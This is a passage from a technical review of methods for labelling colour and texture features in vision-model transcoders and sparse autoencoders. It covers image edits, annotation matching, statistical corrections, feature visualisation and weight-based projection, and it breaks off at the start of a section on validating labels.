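| Arias and colleagues | Colours of shapes and words | Neurons and final answers | CLIP with a convolutional encoder |
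| de Paolis and colleagues | Type of synthetic texture | Whole layers | CLIP, DINOv2, iGPT, VGG-19 |

### Telling green from grass

A feature that responds to green squares in a hue test may have fired on a photograph of a lawn for a reason other than its colour. A researcher can test whether green was the cause by editing the photograph and seeing which changes reduce the activation.

Converting an image of a lawn to greyscale removes the colour but keeps the blades of grass. Shifting the hue makes the lawn purple. The researcher can also shuffle the image's patches, cutting along the model's own grid so that the contents of each patch stay the same. Shuffling the pixels inside each patch destroys the blades but keeps the colours.

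These are the results one would expect for three kinds of feature:

| Edited photograph | Feature for green | Feature for thin lines | Feature for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale lawn | Falls | Stays high | Mostly stays high |
| Purple lawn | Falls | Stays high | Mostly stays high |
| Red car turned green | Rises | No change | No change |
| Lawn with patches shuffled | Stays high | Stays high | May fall slightly |
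| Lawn with pixels shuffled inside each patch | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

If a feature's activation falls in both the greyscale and the pixel-shuffled versions of an image, the feature probably depends on green and thin lines together. Shuffling whole patches reveals little with a lawn, which still looks like a lawn afterwards, but it works better with objects that have distinct parts, such as dogs and cars. Photographs of brushes or coarse fur could help distinguish a response to thin lines from a response to grass.

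For neurons, researchers have turned the greyscale comparison into a colour selectivity index. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) gives the formula:

α = 1 − Σ w′ / Σ w

Here w is a neuron's activation on one of its top patches, and w′ is its activation on the greyscale version of that patch. If the activations sum to 80 in colour and 20 in greyscale, the index is 0.75. The paper treats a neuron as highly colour-selective above 0.25 and nearly colour-blind below 0.1. Those cut-offs may not suit transcoders, because a small drop can push a feature out of the top k and reduce its activation to zero.

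A large fall in activation when the image is converted to greyscale is good evidence that the feature depends on visible colour, but a small fall is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found a link between objects and their usual colours, so a feature for things that are usually green might still fire on a grey lawn. Hue-shifting doesn't solve this, because the usual colour can still be read from the activations when the object is shown in a different colour. Cars and painted walls are better test objects, since they have no single typical colour.

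In vision-language models, a colour feature may also respond to the colour's written name. Arias and colleagues gave CLIP images of colour names printed in a different colour on a white background. CLIP's colour label matched the written word in 81% of cases and the colour of the letters in 17%. They also found neurons, some in fairly early layers, that responded both to a colour and to its name. Tests of a "red" feature should therefore include the word "red" in blue letters and the word "blue" in red letters.

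### Synthetic images and the training data

The main objection to plain squares and gratings is that they look very different from the images used to train models and dictionaries. A feature might respond to a red square but not to red in photographs. TopK makes this worse because it selects the same number of features however unusual the image is, so even a plain red image could activate features unrelated to red.

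*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* measured the gap between synthetic and real images for hue in whole layers. The median was 3.4° on synthetic images and 8.0° on selected regions of real ones, so hue measurements may carry over to photographs, but less precisely.

Dictionaries also differ in how well they handle simple images. Ding and colleagues' transcoders worked well on icons after training on photographs, but a dictionary with fewer active features might do worse. Damianos and colleagues' transcoders were trained partly on CLEVR's rendered shapes, so they are good candidates for a hue test in Gemma 3's decoder.

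Before interpreting a tuning curve, a researcher can calculate the transcoder's FVU on the synthetic images and compare the feature's strongest response to those images with its strongest response to photographs. Arias and colleagues did the second check for neurons and set aside any neuron whose highest activation on their synthetic images was less than half its highest activation on ImageNet.

The objection applies less to edited photographs, because they keep natural outlines and layouts. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) filled natural outlines with random textures or colours and tested whether linear probes could separate figure from background. Probes trained on natural images were 96.5% to 98.6% accurate on the edited images, only slightly less accurate than probes trained on the edited images themselves. The edits therefore left most of the information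 about shape intact, but the result doesn't show how individual colour or texture features would respond.

An edited photograph of a purple lawn, like a plain coloured square, is rare in the training data, and changing the lawn's hue can also change its brightness. If the researcher recolours only part of an image, the edit may leave a thin border that activates an edge feature. It is therefore best to use both plain squares and edited photographs. If a feature peaks at green on plain squares but still fires strongly on a purple lawn, "green" is at most part of the right label.

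## Matching features to measured or annotated image properties

A researcher can take a large set of ordinary images, list known properties of each one, and calculate which property a feature's activation follows most closely. This method uses statistics instead of visual inspection of examples, and it includes images that do not activate the feature as well as those that do. It can also reveal responses to properties that nobody thought to draw in a set of controlled images.

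Matching a feature to an image property requires two lists of numbers for the same images or patches, the feature's activations and the property's values. These values can come from the pixels or from annotations, and might record how red each patch is, or 1 for "striped" and 0 for "not striped". A score measures how well the two lists agree. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 published ways of checking a unit's label fit this form, although many look quite different.

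### Properties measured from pixels

Pixel measurements are cheap and don't depend on anyone's choice of words. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, used them to study how whole layers arrange images. They took 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured three properties of each:

- edge density, the share of pixels that an edge detector marks as edges
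- colour warmth, a comparison of the red and blue channels averaged over the image
- texture complexity, the variation in the strength of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels

For each property, they made three groups of 100 images, one with the highest values, one from the middle and one with the lowest, for nine groups in total. They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer's activation space and calculated the percentage that shared at least one group with it. A random arrangement would give 15.2%. In the early layers of all four models they tested, the figure was above 48%.

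The models differed more in their later layers. The share fell in ViT and ConvNeXt, which were trained to classify images, but stayed high in DINOv2. In iGPT, which was trained to predict the next pixel, it rose to 51% in the middle layers. When Mahaut and Baroni separated the three properties, colour had a strong influence in every model, especially iGPT. The early layers of iGPT depended much less on edges and texture than those of the other models.

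This is good evidence that low-level properties account for much of the arrangement of early layers. The 48% figure is probably too high, because the groups leave out most images with in-between values, which would be the hardest to separate. The study compares whole activation vectors, so it can't show whether any single direction, let alone a dictionary feature, varies with warmth or texture.

The same kind of measurement would work on a transcoder if the researcher took it patch by patch. In Gemma 3's decoder, that means measuring the 56 × 56-pixel block beneath each token. Each measurement treats some different patches as the same:

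| Property | Measurement on a patch | Patches it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Average position on a red–green and a yellow–blue axis | Fine red and green checks with plain grey |
| Brightness | Average luminance | Black and white stripes with mid-grey |
| Texture | Variance of brightness | Stripes with speckles |
| Line orientation | Main direction of brightness change | A thin line with the edge of an object |

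Ordinary correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall. A feature for mid-grey would have a near-zero correlation with brightness, because its activation drops for both darker and lighter patches. Hue causes a similar problem because red lies at both ends of the scale. Dividing brightness or hue into ranges, and treating each range as a separate yes-or-no property, avoids both problems. None of the studies discussed here includes this patch-level test on a transcoder.

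### Annotated images and fixed vocabularies

Some properties, such as "woven" or "furry", are hard to calculate from pixels, so researchers used annotations instead. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection called Broden, with labels including 584 objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. People labelled most of the concepts pixel by pixel, but the texture labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colour names.

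For each unit of a convolutional network, they marked the 0.5% of positions in the whole collection where it fired most strongly. They compared this area M with the area L that carried each label:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between two regions divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

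Two of their results suggest that the matches are not arbitrary. A network trained on greyscale images had almost no colour detectors. When they randomly rotated the fifth layer's activation space, which keeps all its information but replaces each unit with a mixture, the units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. People tend to see patterns in the top examples even for random directions, so matching against annotations was a stricter test here than inspecting those examples. However, the rotation test covered only a late layer and may give a different result for colour in an early one.

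The fixed vocabulary worked worst in the early layers. Bau and colleagues first identified the units that people could interpret, then asked raters whether each automatic label described the image patches that most activated the unit. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. In the fifth, they accepted 71% and 91%. People could therefore describe the first-layer patterns, but Broden often lacked a suitable word. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". *Shape or Texture* (2021) notes that Broden contains no shape concepts, so it has no label for a feature that responds to curves or corners.

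*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. That is a fair objection to calling such units detectors, but the threshold is too strict for common colours because a unit's active area is always 0.5% of the collection. If black covers 12.5% of the pixels, a unit that fires only on black can score at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, so it fails. If all 11 colours were equally common, a perfect colour detector would score 0.055. Researchers applying this method to colour features should therefore compare each score with the highest possible for that colour.

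### Replacing the annotators with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled images. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, then labels each neuron with the word whose scores best match its activations. Labelling five layers of a network took about four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

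Oikarinen and Weng's method recovered some colours from the first layer of a convolutional network, but it shares two faults with the usual display of top images. It averages a neuron's activation over the image, and the score they prefer uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. They acknowledge that ignoring location makes low-level concepts harder to detect and that the labels are sometimes too high-level. Their score does usefully lower the rank of words that fit the top images of many neurons.

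In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label each of the 768 dimensions of the MLP output in every block of four vision transformers. A transcoder is trained to predict this same output. They kept only the labels that scored above their layer's average, about 320 per layer, and sorted them into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every model and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE they made up almost half of the middle-layer labels.

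The trend is consistent across models with different training, which suggests that transcoders trained on early encoder MLPs could recover colour features. The exact shares are less reliable because more than half of the MLP outputs have no label and each word belongs to only one category, so "orange" counts as a colour even if the images show the fruit. The remaining vocabulary includes 45 words for colours and 74 for textures and materials, compared with 449 for objects and machines. In the first layer of one model, 19 outputs received the label "green". They might respond to different greens, or to green in different parts of the image, but a single common word can't distinguish them.

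### Ding and colleagues' test on transcoders

Ding and colleagues provide the closest test of annotation matching on transcoders. They studied how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry", and suspected that the models rely on concrete cues like fire or a frowning face. To trace those cues, they needed to name every transcoder feature involved.

They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts, or about 200 icons per concept. For each concept, they set aside 10 icons for tracing and used the rest as reference images. They named the features in four steps:

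1. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed ten words for the visual elements of each icon. Ding and colleagues pooled the words for all the icons of a concept into one vocabulary.
2. GPT-5-nano went through the icons again and decided which words from the vocabulary each one supported. It also assigned each word a grounding type, which describes how the icon expresses it: perceptual (such as a colour or shape), object, abstract or textual.
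3. For each feature and word, Ding and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the feature's average activation on an icon and the word's presence. Spearman correlation compares the order of the values, not their size. They standardised the results to get a score P for how well feature i fits word j.
4. When they traced an individual icon k, they multiplied that score by G, which is 1 if the word is present in the icon and 0 if it isn't:

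Score(i, j | k) = P(i, j) × G(j, k)

The ten highest-scoring words became the feature's label for that icon. The last step acts as a gate and is meant to handle features with several meanings. For example, a feature that responds to both red and circles is labelled "red" but not "circle" on a red icon that contains no circle.

Ding and colleagues then measured how much each grounding type contributed to recognising the concept. They started from the model's score for the concept and passed credit back through the layers, dividing it among features in proportion to their positive contributions. They report that perceptual features dominate the early layers. In their CLIP results, perceptual features have the largest share at every layer, while the share of the other types grows gradually with depth. DINOv2 showed broadly the same trend.

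By contrast, Dorszewski and colleagues found that colour labels had almost disappeared from the last layer of the models they studied. The difference may be partly because "perceptual" is a much broader category than colour. Ding and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5-nano included position, direction, outline and visual style, so "left" and "illustration" count as perceptual along with "red". The large perceptual share therefore doesn't mean that colour and texture features make up an equally large share. The two studies also used different images, and one counted labels while the other counted credit.

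One comparison suggests that the labels do carry information about the features. On icons that contained written words, many of CLIP's traces moved from perceptual features to textual ones. This shift was much less pronounced in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Both models were tested with the same icons and annotations, so the difference probably comes from the features. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Ding and colleagues had to define concept scores differently for DINOv2, which has no text encoder.

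### What the human checks cover

Ding and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano's grounding types matched the human majority for 84.6% of the 319 words on which a majority of annotators agreed. These came from a sample of 375 words from the traces, each judged by three people. The annotators saw the icon, its abstract concept and the word, were asked "how is the concept expressed?", and chose from descriptions such as "a visible visual property" or "a visible thing or scene element".

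The annotators never saw which other icons activated the feature, or how strongly. Their check therefore validates the word's type in that icon, not whether the word matches the feature. If the method had attached "red" to a feature that responds to circles, an annotator looking at a red circle would still have confirmed that "red" was a visible property.

Their other checks have the same limitation. One supports the presence annotations: annotators found that an average of 0.68 of an icon's ten words were missing from the picture, compared with 8.36 when the words came from a random list. In another, a majority of annotators saw a specific relation to the abstract concept for 74.6% of the words from the traces, compared with 22.9% when the researchers substituted a different concept. But the words come from a vocabulary built from that concept's icons, so even a random feature would probably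 receive related words. A more informative control would have kept the concept and shuffled the features.

### Weak points of the icon labels

Averaging a feature's activations over the patches discards where it fired. If an icon shows a red heart with a black outline, the average doesn't show whether the feature fired on the red area or on the outline. The average also understates strong, local responses.

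The icons cause a different problem, which is probably the study's most serious weakness for texture. Their plain backgrounds remove much of the association between objects and scenery in photographs, but most icons have flat colours and little surface detail. The transcoders learned their features from ImageNet photographs, where fur, gravel and woven cloth are common. A feature for coarse fur may never fire on an icon, or may fire on something like dense black strokes and take its label from them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that icons are simpler than natural images and that their results may not carry over to cluttered scenes.

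The gate also gives common words such as "black" an advantage. Suppose "black" is present in 90% of a concept's icons and "dotted" in 5%, and both fit a feature equally well. "Black" passes the gate on 18 times as many icons, so it will appear in far more traces. This could raise the perceptual share in every layer. The bias would be easy to measure by running the same procedure on shuffled activations and counting how often each word appears.

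The gate also makes poor labels hard to notice, since every word in a label is one that GPT-5-nano marked as present in the icon. The procedure as described cannot return "no match", so a feature for a subtle gradient that the vocabulary has no word for still receives the best available words, which can change from one icon to the next. For finding low-level features, it would be better to publish the pre-gating scores and leave a feature unnamed when its best score is low.

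### Choosing a score

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of images. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting correct labels. In one test, they removed half of the images marked as containing a concept, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of marked images by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests, but only five clearly did: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve.

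Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept appeared in more than about 10% of the images, nearly all the scores could detect the overly broad label, but below that many of them barely changed when the label was too broad. One score that failed checks only whether the top-activating images contain the concept, which is in effect what people do when they look at those images. It can't distinguish "red" from "colourful" for a feature that fires only on red, because both words fit all the top images.

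Spearman correlation, which Ding and colleagues used, failed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as a classifier's output neurons. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outranks every incorrect one, Pearson correlation averaged 0.877 and Spearman only 0.085.

This result is less damaging for transcoders than for ordinary neurons. An ordinary neuron has a different activation on almost every image, so its Spearman correlation with a concept depends mostly on the order of images that don't contain the concept. If a concept appears in 1% of the images, a neuron with its highest activations on exactly those images still has a correlation of only about 0.17. A transcoder feature is zero on most images, and Spearman correlation gives all the zeros the same rank. Ding and colleagues' CLIP features are inactive on about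 95% of icons on average, so they should avoid most of this problem.

Faint activations can still distort the Spearman correlation. For example, a feature might fire on 5% of the images, strongly on the 1% that contain stripes and very weakly on the other 4%. Its Spearman correlation with stripes is about 0.46, because each faint response ranks far above the zeros, while its Pearson correlation can be close to 1. Pearson correlation is therefore the better default. A few extreme activations can dominate it, however, so it makes sense to check that the same property has the highest correlation by both measures.

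### Correcting for many comparisons

Matching also requires many statistical tests. Comparing the 40,960 features in one of Damianos and colleagues' transcoders with 50 properties takes 2,048,000 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 102,400 pairs would pass by chance even if no feature were correlated with any property.

Ding and colleagues encountered this problem in a separate analysis, where they tested whether the most important words in a trace also often accompany the concept in training captions. With 10 icons for each of 100 concepts, 14.1% of the correlations passed the usual threshold, but none did after correction. They don't report a similar correction for the feature labels. Each feature-label correlation comes from roughly 190 reference icons, so an unrelated word will typically have a correlation of about 0.07 in either direction by chance. If a concept's vocabulary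 has 100 words, the highest correlation will reach about 0.18 by chance. This is an approximation, and it is less accurate for features that fire on only a few icons.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,048,000 tests it gives about 0.000000024, which would reject many real matches. Ding and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in their caption analysis, and it suits a search for features better because it limits the expected share of false matches among those that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

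p(i) ≤ (i/m) × q

Here i is the position in the sorted list and q is the acceptable share of false matches, such as 0.05. Every pair up to that position passes. If 1% of the pairs pass with q = 0.05, the effective threshold is 0.0005.

P-values computed over patches need care because neighbouring patches resemble each other. A photograph of a clear sky may supply 100 blue patches, but together they are close to a single observation. It is safer to shuffle the property maps between whole images many times, keeping every patch in its position, and recalculate the correlations each time. This also helps avoid confusing colour with position, because a feature that fires on the upper rows will correlate with blue even after shuffling, so its original correlation will not look unusual beside the shuffled ones.

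With so much data, statistical significance alone isn't enough to establish a match. Yang and colleagues' collection contains about 7.2 million image tokens, and if they were all independent, a correlation of 0.001 would pass the usual threshold. The researcher should therefore also set a minimum strength for a match, then confirm it on images not used to choose the label, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

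### Separating correlated properties

Correcting for many comparisons removes matches due to chance, but not those that arise because two properties go together. Patches with many edges usually also have a high variance of brightness, so a feature that follows one will appear to follow the other. Partial correlation measures the link between a feature x and a property y after removing what a second property z can explain:

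r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a feature correlates at 0.6 with edge density and 0.5 with variance, and the two properties correlate at 0.8 with each other. The feature's correlation with variance drops to 0.04 after controlling for edge density, while its correlation with edge density is still 0.38 after controlling for variance. Edge density is therefore the better label, although the raw correlations were close.

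With more than two properties, the researcher can fit a regression that predicts the activation from all of them, then remove one at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes on new images. The regression can also include objects. If a feature seems to follow yellow, the researcher can add "lemon" and "banana" as properties and check whether yellow still helps to predict the activation. Comparing patches within a single class is simpler and often clearer. Among photographs of cars, for example, a yellow feature should fire more on the yellow ones.

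These methods need a set of images in which the properties don't always occur together. If nearly every green patch in the collection is also grass, the regression can split the weight between "green" and "grass" almost arbitrarily, and the split may change with a different sample of photographs. Adding images of green cars and dry, yellow grass would help. If such images are too rare, the researcher has to use controlled images instead.

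## Generating an image from the feature

The methods so far need images that already exist or that someone designs. Researchers can also generate an image from the feature itself, either by optimising an image until the feature fires strongly or by changing the feature's activation inside the model and rendering the result. In very early layers, they can also convert the encoder vector directly into pixels.

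Optimising an image for a transcoder feature, or converting the feature to pixels, shows what activates it, while rendering an image from a changed activation shows what the feature outputs.

### Optimising an image until the feature fires

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted this technique to vision transformers:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
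2. Make several altered copies of it by shifting the image slightly, changing its colours at random and adding noise to every pixel.
3. Run the copies through the model and add up the unit's activation over all patches.
4. Calculate how each pixel should change to raise the total, and adjust the image slightly in that direction. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the image smooth.
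5. Repeat many times.

Without the altered copies, the process tends to find noise-like patterns that activate the unit but resemble nothing.

The recipe worked on the neurons in the middle of the MLP, and the images for early layers showed edges and textures. The image for one unit in layer 5 looked like gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, that unit fired on nearly all the gravel patches but not on the lizard. The recipe failed on the attention keys, queries and values. Ghiasi and colleagues think this is because those vectors pack many concepts into 768 numbers, whereas the middle of the MLP has 3,072. If so, the method should work well on transcoder features, but this is untested. The optimisation would have to use the activation before ReLU and TopK, because a feature at zero provides no gradient for changing the pixels.

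Some parts of the recipe could distort low-level features. The random colour changes may blur the result for a feature that responds to a narrow range of hues, and the smoothness penalty discourages fine texture. Shifting the image is a problem for features like the L-shaped corner that fires only when it lines up with the patch grid. It would be sensible to repeat the optimisation with each of these turned off.

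### Whether optimised images help people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), people saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with optimised ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural images were mostly more helpful across the network, including in the lower layers, where the optimised images showed stripes, colours and textures.

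Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models. Natural images again did better. They chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe for transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify, so their study doesn't show how well that recipe works.

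The test also favours natural images because its photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation on ImageNet. A participant could therefore match dogs with dogs without knowing whether the unit responds to brown, to fur or to dogs. The ten-point advantage is good evidence that natural images help people predict activations on typical photographs, but not that they help people tell whether a unit responds to a colour, a texture or an object.

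Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimised images can be misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that gave each unit in the last layer the optimised image of a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that, through the first two thirds of the unmodified network's layers, the activations for a class's optimised image were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. They recommend using optimised images to explore a network, but not to confirm what a unit does.

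Their comparison covers units in the last layer, and they accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using the method on a colour feature in layer 1, where much less computation separates the feature from the pixels.

But they also prove that an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible is not enough to predict its activations on other images, even if the unit only computes a weighted sum of pixel values. For example, one feature might have weights of −0.1, 1 and −0.1 for red, green and blue, and another −1, 1 and −1. Both respond most to pure green, so optimisation gives the same picture for both. On white, where all three channels are 1, the first feature's activation is 0.8 and the second's is −1. Someone who saw only the optimised images would call both features "green", although the first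 is closer to a brightness feature.

### Newer optimisation methods for transformers

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image by matching activation distributions instead of maximising the unit's activation. It collects the patches that activate the unit most, records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers, and optimises an image until its own activations match that distribution. To leave out irrelevant background, it weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation.

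The method works on large vision transformers. It was used to generate images for the ImageNet classes of one such model, ViT-L/16. A separate CLIP model identified the correct class for 68% of these images, compared with 4% for an older optimisation method and 65% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated the new images as clearer than those from earlier methods.

This is an improvement, but most of the evidence concerns object classes. The three main tasks in the human study compared generated images with each other, so they don't show that generated images are now more helpful than natural ones. The method also starts from the top-activating patches. If the patches for a yellow feature all come from lemons, the generated image will probably have a lemon's dimpled skin too. Generating an image for a unit inside the network takes two to three minutes, so 1,000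 features would take 33 to 50 hours.

### Changing a feature and rendering the result

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, made a small picture, called a feature icon, for each feature of an SAE. The SAE had learned from CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images, where each embedding is a single vector of 1,280 numbers for the whole image. The procedure was:

1. Take the embedding of a standard template image and calculate its SAE features.
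2. Set one feature to 7.5 times the highest activation it reached in the dataset.
3. Convert the features back into an embedding, and add the part of the original embedding that the SAE had failed to reproduce.
4. Give the result to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings.

Comparing the icon with the template shows what the feature adds. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the change. Daujotas then gave Gemini each feature's top-activating images, the template and the icon, and asked it to label the feature. The reviewer rated 63% of 200 labels as good or great.

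Daujotas reports that the icons helped to clarify ambiguous features. That is plausible, since an icon can show which of several shared properties the feature changes. But the post gives no score for labels made without icons, so we can't tell from the 63% how much the icons helped. A follow-up could measure this by labelling the same 200 features with and without icons, and having a reviewer score the labels without knowing which were which.

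The method worked less well for some low-level features. Icons for text and fine compression artefacts stayed very close to the template, even though compression artefacts and small differences in light or shadow were among the most active features. An unchanged icon could mean that the feature has little effect, or only that Kandinsky cannot render it.

To make an icon for a transcoder feature in a vision encoder, a researcher would add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the MLP's output, run the remaining layers and render the final tokens. The picture would show the feature's effect after the later layers have processed it.

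### How encoders store colour

Rendering can also show whether colour survives to the end of an encoder. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the final tokens of SigLIP and SigLIP 2, relatives of Gemma 3's encoder. They then swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs, encoded both versions, and looked for a single matrix Q that converts each original token x into the corresponding token of the swapped image:

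x_swapped ≈ Qx

They required Q to preserve lengths and angles, and required a second application to undo the first, as it does when swapping two channels. On new photographs, applying Q to the tokens and rendering them gave almost the same picture as swapping red and blue in the pixels before encoding. So, in these encoders, exchanging red and blue is close to applying the same geometric operation to every token, one that leaves some directions in the token space unchanged and reverses others.

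Reducing the blue channel by 10% also corresponded to a matrix, and applying that matrix repeatedly removed more and more blue, as expected. A third matrix turned the tokens of greyscale photographs into tokens that rendered in colour. It worked well on things with a predictable colour, such as skin, grass and sky, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that encoders link objects with their usual colours.

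Yang and colleagues failed to find colours in Gemma 3's decoder. These results make it less likely that this was because the encoder had discarded them. The averaging step before the decoder preserves the relation because the same Q applies to every token. The tests used smaller encoders and lower resolutions than Gemma 3 does, so repeating the experiment on Gemma 3's encoder would be worthwhile.

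Q could also help identify colour features in a dictionary trained on these tokens. An SAE feature with encoder vector w responds to a swapped token according to w · Qx, which equals Qw · x because Q is symmetric. If Qw is close to w, the feature ignores the difference between red and blue. If Qw is close to another feature's encoder vector, the two features probably respond to the same pattern with red and blue swapped. Allakhverdov and colleagues studied whole tokens and did not train a dictionary, so this remains a suggestion.

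### Separating the feature from the generator

Any method that renders altered activations can produce details that the feature did not specify. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is unavoidable because many images produce nearly the same activations. A decoder trained on squared error, like Allakhverdov and colleagues', returns roughly the average of those images, which is blurry and loses fine texture. A generative model returns one sharp image, so it has to fill in texture that the activations don't determine. If a feature for orange leads a diffusion model to draw fox fur, the fur may come from the model's training.

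In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate images from the activations of an image classifier. To visualise a concept, they generated one image from the original activations and another with the concept reduced to 25% of its strength, starting both from the same random noise. They repeated this with five different starting points and took the median difference at each pixel. This is a useful control because details that appear in both versions cancel out, and those that change in only one or two of the five pairs have little effect on the median.

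They found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, and suggest that strengthening may produce activations larger than any the diffusion model saw in training. Feature icons made at 7.5 times the maximum activation may have the same problem. Weakening requires a starting image in which the feature is already active, so a single neutral template would not work for every feature.

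Neukirch and colleagues applied the method to concepts that each span several directions, not to SAE or transcoder features. Their difference maps combine the colour channels into one distance, which shows where the image changed but not whether it became redder or greener. Keeping the signed change in each channel would be better for a colour feature.

The median cannot remove a detail that the generator adds every time it is given the feature. If the generator always draws orange things as furry, fur will appear in all five differences. One can test whether the feature depends on the fur by running the rendered images back through the encoder and measuring the feature's activation before and after smoothing the fur away. If the activation stays the same, the feature did not depend on the fur.

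Perera and colleagues use re-encoding to compare whole sets of activations. In their best results, the cosine distance between the original and re-encoded activations was 0.041 for DINOv3 and 0.282 for SigLIP 2, where 0 is a perfect match. Pictures rendered from SigLIP 2's activations therefore need more cautious interpretation. Allakhverdov and colleagues' colour swap is more reliable than these figures might suggest, because a decoder that painted objects in their usual colours would not have reproduced the swapped ones.

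### Projecting the encoder vector back to pixels

A picture made directly from the weights avoids the generator altogether. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) points out that each number in a token starts out as a filter applied to one patch. If p is the list of pixel values in a patch, E is the embedding matrix and e is the position vector, the token is Ep + e. A feature with encoder vector w that reads this token computes

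w · (Ep + e) = (Eᵀw) · p + w · e

Eᵀw has one number for every pixel and colour channel, so it can be displayed as a small picture of the pattern that activates the feature. Averaging each channel over the patch gives the colour the feature responds to most strongly, and subtracting that average reveals any stripes or edges. Unlike an optimised image, the picture preserves the size of each weight, so it would distinguish the two "green" features in the earlier example. The term w · e shows whether the feature also responds more strongly at certain positions.

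This is exact, apart from the SAE's own offsets, for an SAE trained on the tokens before the first block, but only approximate for a transcoder, whose input has already been through attention and normalisation. Attention is the bigger problem, because normalisation mostly changes the strength of the pattern from patch to patch. Dunefsky and colleagues split a transcoder's input into the outputs of earlier components. Split this way, the input in the first block consists of the patch and one attention output. In the sixth block, it consists of the patch, six attention outputs and five MLP outputs, so the pixel picture may explain very little.

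One can test how accurate the picture is by correlating (Eᵀw) · p with the feature's activation before ReLU and TopK across a few thousand real patches. A high correlation would mean that the picture describes most of the feature's behaviour.

### Reading transcoder features from their weights

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to describe transcoder features in language models. The method compares a feature's encoder vector with the vocabulary, as Dunefsky and colleagues did, and keeps the unusually strong matches. It then adds words that describe the earlier transcoder features that feed into the feature most strongly. Each candidate word is run through the model and discarded if it fails to activate the feature. On GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the descriptions were as good as or better than those from standard methods for features that respond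 to particular words, but the method is weak for features that depend on context.

The closest work on images is *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which extracts patterns from the weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier and projects them into pixels through the embedding weights. The strongest patterns include curve segments specific to each digit. In overfitted models, some patterns concentrate on stray pixels near the edge, a fault that top-activating images might not reveal. The method relies on the classifier's bilinear MLP, a special kind that can be analysed exactly. The images have no colour, and the patterns are not transcoder features.

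None of these studies applies a weight-based description to transcoder features on images. In an encoder's first block, a researcher could describe features with pixel pictures instead of vocabulary words, and test each picture by showing it to the model as a single patch. Features in Gemma 3's decoder can't be mapped back to pixels as simply. Describing them by their effect on the output is more promising, because the decoder produces words. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compare a feature's decoder vector with the output vocabulary to see which words the feature makes more likely. A visual feature that promotes "red" or "striped" would be a good candidate for closer study, although they warn that these output words can be noisy. A feature may also promote "red" because it responds to strawberries.

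## Testing whether the label is right

If a label such as "blue" or "striped" is right, someone who knows the label but hasn't seen the activations should be able to pick out the new patches on which the feature fires. A transcoder feature also changes what the model computes, so a full check covers that effect too.

### Predicting activations on new patches

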